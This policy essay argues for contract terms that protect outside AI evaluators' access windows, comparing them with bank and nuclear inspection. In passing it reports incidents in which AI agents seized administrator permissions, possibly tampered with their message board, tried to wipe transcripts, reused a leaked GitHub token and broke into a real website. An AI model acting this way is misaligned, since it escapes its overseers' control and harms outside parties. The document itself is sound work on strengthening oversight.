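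If METR discovered that Anthropic had switched off an important monitoring system for a week, it could tell the company's leaders and describe the failure in a report. It couldn't stop a model's release, fine the company for hiding the logs or order it to restart the system. A bank regulator could order a bank to fix a failure by a set date and penalise it for missing the deadline.

Anthropic also chose METR. Ending the placement might breach a contract and would certainly attract criticism, but no US law would require Anthropic to admit a replacement. If a bank drove away one examiner, the regulator would send another. METR's position inside the company is therefore much less secure than an examiner's inside a bank.

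The OCC gets most of its money from fees on the banks it supervises, and the NRC also relies heavily on fees from the companies it regulates. But a bank can't negotiate its fee with the examiners or give the work to a more lenient agency midway through an examination. Anthropic, by contrast, pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have other business together, including a joint business group that, according to Tom's Guide, they already run under a partnership announced in December 2025. A compulsory fee, paid into a fund that Anthropic didn't control, would be much more like the fees banks pay. METR avoids the problem by taking no payment.

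The comparison also makes embedded evaluation seem larger than it currently is. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that large banks get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. More evaluators and better manuals could eventually fix the lack of staff and standards, but they wouldn't give the evaluators any legal power.

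One reasonable objection to giving them that power is that banks accept intrusive supervision partly in return for deposit insurance, which protects their customers and helps the banks attract money, while AI developers get no comparable benefit from the state. The objection is weaker for nuclear power, where the main reason for inspection is that an accident could harm people who never agreed to take the risk. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or could attack other companies' systems on its own, also puts such people at risk. Amodei seems to accept part of this argument, since he called on governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment.

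The table compares METR's position with the regulators'. The entry for company audits is about the PCAOB's inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong.

| Inspection | Who sets the duration | Who can end access | What obstruction can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medicines | The FDA, within reasonable limits | The FDA | The factory's drugs become illegal to sell |
| Company audits | The PCAOB | The PCAOB, though the Chinese authorities could block it | Trading bans on the auditor's clients after two consecutive years |
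| EU competition law | The European Commission | The European Commission | Up to 1% of turnover for breaking a seal |
| Large US banks | The regulator, with a full examination due every 12 months | The regulator | Fines, binding orders, removal of executives or prison |
| US nuclear plants | The NRC, whose inspectors are always stationed there | The NRC | Fines or loss of the operating licence |
| METR at Anthropic | METR and Anthropic, by agreement | Probably Anthropic, though the terms are not public | Public criticism and possibly a claim for breach of contract |

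## Contract terms that keep an access window from being cut short

METR can't fine Anthropic or take away its licence, so it has only the rights in its contract. A good contract could still prevent most of the delays evaluators have met so far, because their causes are easy to foresee. The table lists the main causes of delay and a contract term that would address each.

| How evaluators lose time | Example | Term that addresses it |
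|---|---|---|
| Late start | OpenAI supplied the full copy of the agents' message board late on the last day of METR's first visit | The count of days begins only when all promised access works |
| Missing documents | METR's early transcripts covered about 30% of the sampled messages | A right to extend the window |
| Outages and usage limits | Testers told Axios that they had to share one endpoint | Stopping the clock; guaranteed computing capacity |
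| Replaced checkpoint | Apollo Research received two checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 in three days | A preserved checkpoint and a retesting rule |
| Earlier release date | No public case | A release hold |
| Withdrawn credentials | No public case | Limited grounds, with written reasons and public notice |
| Deleted logs | OpenAI erased some agents' messages when it replaced a system on 6 July | Retention of records |
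| Silent exit | METR's pilot allowed it, but there is no public case | Public notice of withdrawal |
| Slow approval of the report | OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, though METR reports no delay | A deadline for review and an independent person to settle disputes |

There are no public examples of a developer cutting a window short in the most conspicuous ways, such as cancelling an auditor's password. This may be because companies keep such cases quiet, but a developer that wants less scrutiny also has little need to revoke access when it can answer requests slowly. A contract that covers only early termination would therefore miss most of the problem.

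### When the count begins

The count of access days should start only when everything promised to the evaluators is in place and working. The two sides can agree on a checklist in advance. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it could have covered the model versions, the questionnaire answers, and the setup guide for OpenAI's Codex coding software that METR received. If the answers had arrived four days late, the count would have started the day they arrived, and METR could have used the model in the meantime.

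A developer might worry that evaluators could postpone the start of the access window indefinitely by complaining about trivial gaps. The contract could give evaluators two business days to report anything missing, after which the window would start anyway.

### Stopping the clock

Stopping the clock means that days without the promised access do not count toward the window, so the end date moves later. A day when evaluators have only part of the agreed computing capacity can count as that fraction of a day.

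A contract can keep a 20-business-day window open until evaluators have had the equivalent of 20 full days of access, with a day at half capacity counting as half a day. If an outage takes three days and the connection runs at half capacity on four others, the first 20 days count as 20 − 3 − (4 × 0.5) = 15. The evaluators are owed five more, so the window ends on day 25 instead of day 20. If a second outage takes day 23, the end moves to day 26.

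Counting access time in proportion to the token capacity provided only works if the contract states the guaranteed capacity. OpenAI let METR use 40 million tokens a minute on its first visit after the Hugging Face attack and 400 million on its third. Under a guarantee of 400 million, the two-day first visit would have counted as a fifth of a day. That overstates the loss, since the investigators could still read transcripts and interview staff at the lower limit. The formula can also understate a loss, because an outage in the fifteenth hour of a 16-hour run may spoil the whole run. But both sides can calculate it quickly, which is better than arguing about how much work was lost. Several evaluators testing at once would each need their own guarantee.

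Someone also has to record the interruptions, and evaluators can't be expected to do it from memory. METR (2026) reports that a thief used one of its keys for three weeks in March and consumed credits worth about $600,000. METR's staff overlooked this partly because tests of unreleased models had accustomed them to frequent connection errors, many of them spurious. If experienced evaluators can mistake a theft for ordinary connection trouble, they probably can't reconstruct how many hours of access they lost. An automatic log of successful and failed requests, visible to both sides, would settle most disputes about lost access time and might reveal a theft sooner.

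### A new checkpoint on day 15

Suppose the outage took days 4 to 6 and the connection ran at half capacity on days 9 to 12. By the end of day 14, the evaluators have had nine effective days, three spent on setup and six on runs that count. On the morning of day 15, the developer replaces the model with a newer checkpoint.

If the window isn't extended, the evaluators have 11 days left for the new version and six days of results about a model that nobody will release. If the window restarts, it ends on day 34, even though much of the earlier work may still be valid. A reasonable compromise is to give the evaluators two extra days to run a selection of their tests on the new version and compare the results with the old ones, then add the time needed to repeat any tests whose results no longer hold.

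| What happens after the replacement | Days added | Window ends |
|---|---|---|
| The clock keeps running, with no retesting rule | 0 | Day 25 |
| The comparison finds no material change | 2 | Day 27 |
| Half the earlier runs need repeating | 5 | Day 30 |
| All the earlier runs need repeating | 8 | Day 33 |
| The count starts again | 9 | Day 34 |

The evaluators should choose the tests for the comparison. Before the window opens, the two sides should agree on how large a difference matters. The developer should say what it changed. If the change was meant to fix a fault the evaluators had found, they will need to repeat the test that revealed it and any closely related tests, whatever the rest of the comparison shows.

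A short comparison is much better at confirming a score than at confirming that a behaviour never happens. With 20 parallel slots and 16-hour runs, evaluators can complete 180 runs in six full days, but only 60 in two. If a dangerous behaviour never appears, 180 runs put its rate below about 1.7% with 95% confidence, while 60 runs only put it below about 4.9%. A two-day check therefore can't provide the same assurance as the first six days, so evaluators should repeat the tests for rare behaviours in full if the new training could plausibly have affected them.

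The developer must also keep the old checkpoint available, in case the evaluators need to check whether a surprising difference comes from the model or from their own software. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practices among the industry body's member developers, notes that repeating an evaluation may require a nearly identical model and full documentation of the original procedure, and that these are often difficult to obtain. They will be much easier to obtain if the developer knows from the start that it has to keep them.

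A developer could still change the model the day after the window closes. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which their findings are valid, and that the findings expire automatically when those conditions no longer hold. The developer would then have a reason to ask for a comparison between the new version and the audited one, since without it the developer couldn't cite the earlier report in support of the new version.

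### Keeping the records

In an incident investigation, evidence may be gone before the access window opens, and the AI agents being investigated may have been able to tamper with it. For example, OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had obtained administrator permissions on the computers that hosted it. METR thought it unlikely that they had materially altered the board, but couldn't rule it out. Some agents had also tried to trigger resets of their working environment, which would have wiped the recent part of their transcripts.

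The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them within the time and computing power available. METR's investigators built their own method for reconstructing them during their second visit and checked it against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. They had only two days on site for that visit, and better logs would have saved them the work.

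A retention term should require the developer to copy the relevant logs, with timestamps, as soon as it suspects an incident. The developer should store the copy where its models can't reach it and keep it until the investigators have published. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools for observing AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, because models had started covering up evidence of misbehaviour.

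The model itself is also evidence. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model in the Hugging Face attack, a sensible precaution that need not have destroyed any evidence. A contract could require a developer that does this to keep the encrypted copy and let investigators run it later on isolated computers.

### Release holds

Extending the window from day 20 to day 25 is worth much less if the developer releases the model on day 21. The evaluators could keep testing, but their results would come too late to affect the release decision. A release hold is the developer's commitment not to release the model, or use it more widely, until the window ends.

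A hold on release need not give evaluators a veto. Once the evaluators' time runs out, the developer can release the model regardless of what they found, unless its own policy or the law forbids it. The contract can also limit the delay. If the limit is ten business days past the original end date, the developer in the example could release on day 31, even if the evaluators had to repeat everything and needed until day 33. The developer would have to announce that the tests were unfinished and let the evaluators complete them.

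The delay is the main cost. Five business days are one calendar week, so if a new model would bring in an extra $5 million a day, the delay would postpone $35 million of revenue, and the developer might lose some of it permanently to a rival. By comparison, METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in its six days at OpenAI, an unusually demanding investigation. Five more days at that rate, roughly $67,000 a day, would cost about $330,000, around a hundredth of the postponed revenue.

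This difference also supports the hold. The developer controls most causes of delay, and if it loses a day of sales for each day of missing access, its engineers will have a strong reason to repair the connection. A developer can avoid much of the lost sales by giving access earlier, but not all of it, because the final version of a model arrives late and some outages are nobody's fault.

Developers might accept a weaker term that lets them release the model before the window ends, provided they announce that it hasn't ended and keep the evaluators' access open. This could be tolerable for a model on the developer's own servers, since the developer can still withdraw it or add safeguards if the evaluators find something serious. For a model that anyone can download, the term would be a poor substitute for a hold on release, because the developer can't recall the copies.

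### Security grounds for suspending access

A developer must be able to cut off access quickly when its secrets or other people's computers are at risk. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) was written for a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts, including people from frontier developers. The paper lists seven risks, including stolen credentials and "access persistence", in which an evaluator's access stays active after the agreed period and someone exploits it.

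To prevent access from continuing past its end date, they recommend credentials that expire automatically, contract clauses with an end date, and a termination procedure. The framework has no term for restoring lost days, which is understandable in a paper about security, but ending access on time can conflict with giving evaluators all their days. In the example above, credentials set to expire on day 20 would lock the evaluators out five days early. It would be better to issue one-day credentials that renew automatically until the evaluators have had 20 days of access. These would also be safer than a key that works for a month.

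Evaluators sometimes have to stop testing, as happened in the summer of 2026. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described incidents at two outside testers. UK AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after a cyber evaluation began. The institute stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour. Two of the 19 unauthorised actions involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model reused an access token for the code-sharing site GitHub that another company's agent had left in public view.

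The other tester was Irregular, a company that specialises in cybersecurity evaluations. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them some. The fictional target of one exercise happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the site, apparently mistaking it for part of the test. Irregular paused the evaluations and began repairs.

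In both cases, the evaluators stopped their own tests, and OpenAI doesn't report withdrawing anyone's access. It promised to review how it handles outside testing, including isolation, credential handling, "stop conditions", and how testers notify it of incidents. Faster notice seems reasonable, since UK AISI told OpenAI about the problem on 3 August, six days after detecting it. But evaluators also need conditions for restarting tests, which OpenAI didn't mention. Without them, a justified pause could last until the release date.

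In May, METR had to restrict its own work after a warning that hackers were targeting it. It switched off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it assessed the attack. During the same period, a flaw in its public transcript viewer could have exposed some sensitive model outputs that someone had accidentally put in the wrong database. METR believes the attackers took nothing. This is METR's own account, although its security consultants helped with the investigation.

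If this had happened during a pre-release test, METR would have lost days by behaving responsibly. An evaluator that can't recover those days has a reason to keep working through a suspected attack, or to delay telling the developer. Restoring the time when the evaluator reports promptly and honestly also protects the developer. If the evaluator's own mistake caused the interruption, the contract could restore at most five days, so that a careless evaluator couldn't delay a launch for weeks.

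A suspension can also be narrow. METR (2026) explains that its systems check each request to a model separately and let researchers see transcripts only from models they are authorised to study. Most services accept logins only from approved devices. With controls like these, METR can shut out one person or one laptop while the rest of the team keeps working. It responded to the March theft this way, revoking all of one researcher's access. The stolen key worked only for public models.

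Risk also depends on the type of access. Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to alter a model's internals as the most dangerous kind, and ordinary querying as one of the least dangerous. They describe these ratings as indicative, but the difference is large enough that a scare about the theft of a model's weights needn't stop evaluators from sending it prompts.

| Event | Immediate response | Effect on the window |
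|---|---|---|
| Someone steals an evaluator's key | Cancel the key and issue another | The clock stops until the new key works |
| An agent leaves its test environment | Stop that test and isolate its machines | Other tests continue, and the evaluators recover the lost share of capacity |
| Hackers attack the evaluator | Suspend remote access and move the work to the developer's offices | The clock stops until the evaluators can work on site |
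| One evaluator deliberately copies secrets | End that person's access | A colleague takes over the remaining days |

On-site work suits the most sensitive material because nothing needs to leave the building. Alternatively, under supervised access, a member of the developer's staff handles the data while the evaluator directs the work. METR did this with part of the evidence from the Hugging Face attack. The system that the agents had used as a message board contained about 20 million entries, but METR's copy had only the 1.2 million that began with the agents' usual marker. METR examined the remaining entries with an OpenAI researcher and found that they didn't look like deliberate communication.

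Supervised access is slower for open-ended work, and it lets the developer see what the evaluators are looking for. The contract could therefore count a supervised day as half a day of the access window. If a suspension lasted ten days and the evaluators worked under supervision for six of them, they would use three days of their window and get seven back.

### Ending access early

The contract should allow developers to end access altogether only for a few listed reasons. These might include a serious and deliberate breach of confidentiality by the evaluating organisation, a security failure that it can't or won't repair, or a change in the law that makes the work illegal. An unwelcome finding or a busy launch week shouldn't qualify. A suspension that lasts more than ten business days without substitute access should count as early termination, because the developer could otherwise avoid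 these limits by suspending access indefinitely.

The developer should give written reasons for ending access early and, except in an emergency, give them at least five business days beforehand. This would give the evaluators time to finish their most important runs and save the results. The reasons should be specific enough for an independent person to check afterwards, such as a claim that a particular account downloaded a particular file, because a vague reference to "security" is hard to challenge.

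The public should then learn that the assessment has ended. A short notice could name both parties and give the number of effective days promised and used, which side ended the work, and the general reason. This would rule out the silent exit that METR offered four companies in early 2026. A developer with an innocent reason for withdrawing could add its own explanation to the notice, or delay the notice while fixing a security flaw that publication would reveal. The case for a silent exit was strongest in the first pilot and gets weaker each time a company takes part.

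### Disputes and the approval of reports

An evaluator that disagrees with a suspension needs an answer within days. Before the window opens, the two sides could name an independent expert, agree to share the cost, and require a decision within two business days, with the wait not counted against the access window. The expert would need permission to see confidential evidence and should be someone neither side expects to hire soon. Transluce can already appeal to the Safety and Security Committee, but that committee is part of the OpenAI organisation.

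The same person could settle disputes about redaction. OpenAI could have blocked some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR had an informal understanding that the company would check only for confidential information. Putting that understanding in writing would not have restricted OpenAI any further if it already meant to honour it.

A developer can also weaken a report by approving it slowly. The contract could allow ten business days for review and treat silence as consent. If the two sides still disagreed about one paragraph, the evaluator could publish the rest. The review should come after the testing window, as it did in METR's four-company pilot.

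### The AVERI and Frontier Model Forum proposals

Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and his co-authors, who proposed four levels of AI audit, want standard terms of engagement, partly to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Standard terms would also help with access time. If only one evaluator asks for a clause that stops the clock, it may lose the work to a competitor. If every evaluator used the same contract, the developer would gain nothing by switching.

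Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be able to adjust the scope of their work as problems emerge, and to return after a major release or a serious incident. An auditor with a right to return would lose less if a window closed too soon. They suggest protecting secrets by letting only some members of the audit team read the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. This is reasonable but slower. Two members of a team of six would need three times as many days to read a set of files as the whole team would, and the window should allow for that.

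Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would benefit from stronger rights for auditors. The proposal acknowledges that costs rise with the level of assurance and that developers would need strong incentives to comply.

The Frontier Model Forum is much more cautious and says its report describes current practices rather than prescribing standards. Developers bring in outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which in practice lets developers decide when assessors come and how much they see. The report contains no minimum access period, right to an extension, hold on release or rule on early termination.

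It does contain some statements that evaluators could quote in a negotiation. The Forum accepts that evaluators often need substantial time to design and run their own assessments. It also accepts that reviews of a developer's whole safety argument work best with enough time for thorough analysis, and that reviews of test methods are most valuable early, while the developer can still change the tests. A member that offered three days for this kind of work would depart from its own industry's advice.

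The Forum could also get its members to adopt a release hold together, so that none of them would lose ground to another member by waiting. But competitors that agree to delay their products may breach competition law, and developers outside the Forum could still rush their releases.

### What developers have accepted

A few of these terms are already in use, though mostly in a weak form.

| Term | Position in late 2026 | Main cost to the developer |
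|---|---|---|
| Publishing the access terms | In use in METR's Hugging Face investigation and Transluce's pilot | Criticism of narrow terms |
| Appeals | In use in Transluce's pilot, but to a committee within OpenAI's own organisation | Senior staff time |
| Extending the window | In use, but only with the developer's consent | Staff time and computing |
| Computing capacity | OpenAI raised METR's limits on request; the European code promises enough capacity without a figure | Computing |
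| Automatic expiry of credentials and notice of incidents | Recommended by Hurel and colleagues | Very little |
| Standard contracts and reviews after incidents | Proposed by Brundage and colleagues | Less control over who audits, and when |
| Counting from complete access, stopping the clock, preserving checkpoints | In no published agreement between a developer and an evaluator | Storage, computing and some delay |
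| Release holds and public notice of early termination | In no published agreement between a developer and an evaluator | Later launches and bad publicity |

Developers could plausibly agree to every term except the one in the last row without a change in the law. Stopping the clock places almost no burden on a reliable developer, and keeping a checkpoint for a few months is cheap. A right to extend is harder to negotiate, but a limit such as one extension of ten days would make the commitment predictable.

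A company that agrees to a release hold risks its launch date while its competitors promise nothing. It might still break the hold, because an evaluator would have little to gain by suing. Damages for breach of contract normally cover the losses of whoever sues, and an evaluator that takes no payment loses hardly any money when a model comes out a week early. The people who might suffer from an untested model aren't parties to the contract. A law could apply the same hold to every large developer and let a regulator enforce it. It could also punish companies for delaying access, as the rules on drug inspections do.

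Requiring public notice of early termination has a similar problem, because the companies most likely to end an assessment for a bad reason are the least likely to agree to it. A contract can only partly secure the retention of records. A developer may readily agree to keep its logs for an investigation it has invited, but only a legal duty would cover the weeks before anyone considered inviting investigators.

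These terms would also burden evaluators. If the end of a window moves from day 20 to day 25, a team of six has to supply another 30 person-days, perhaps when it has already promised to start on another company's model. The contract should therefore let evaluators decline some or all of the restored time, but require them to state in their report how many days they declined, so that readers don't blame the developer for the evaluators' shortage of staff.
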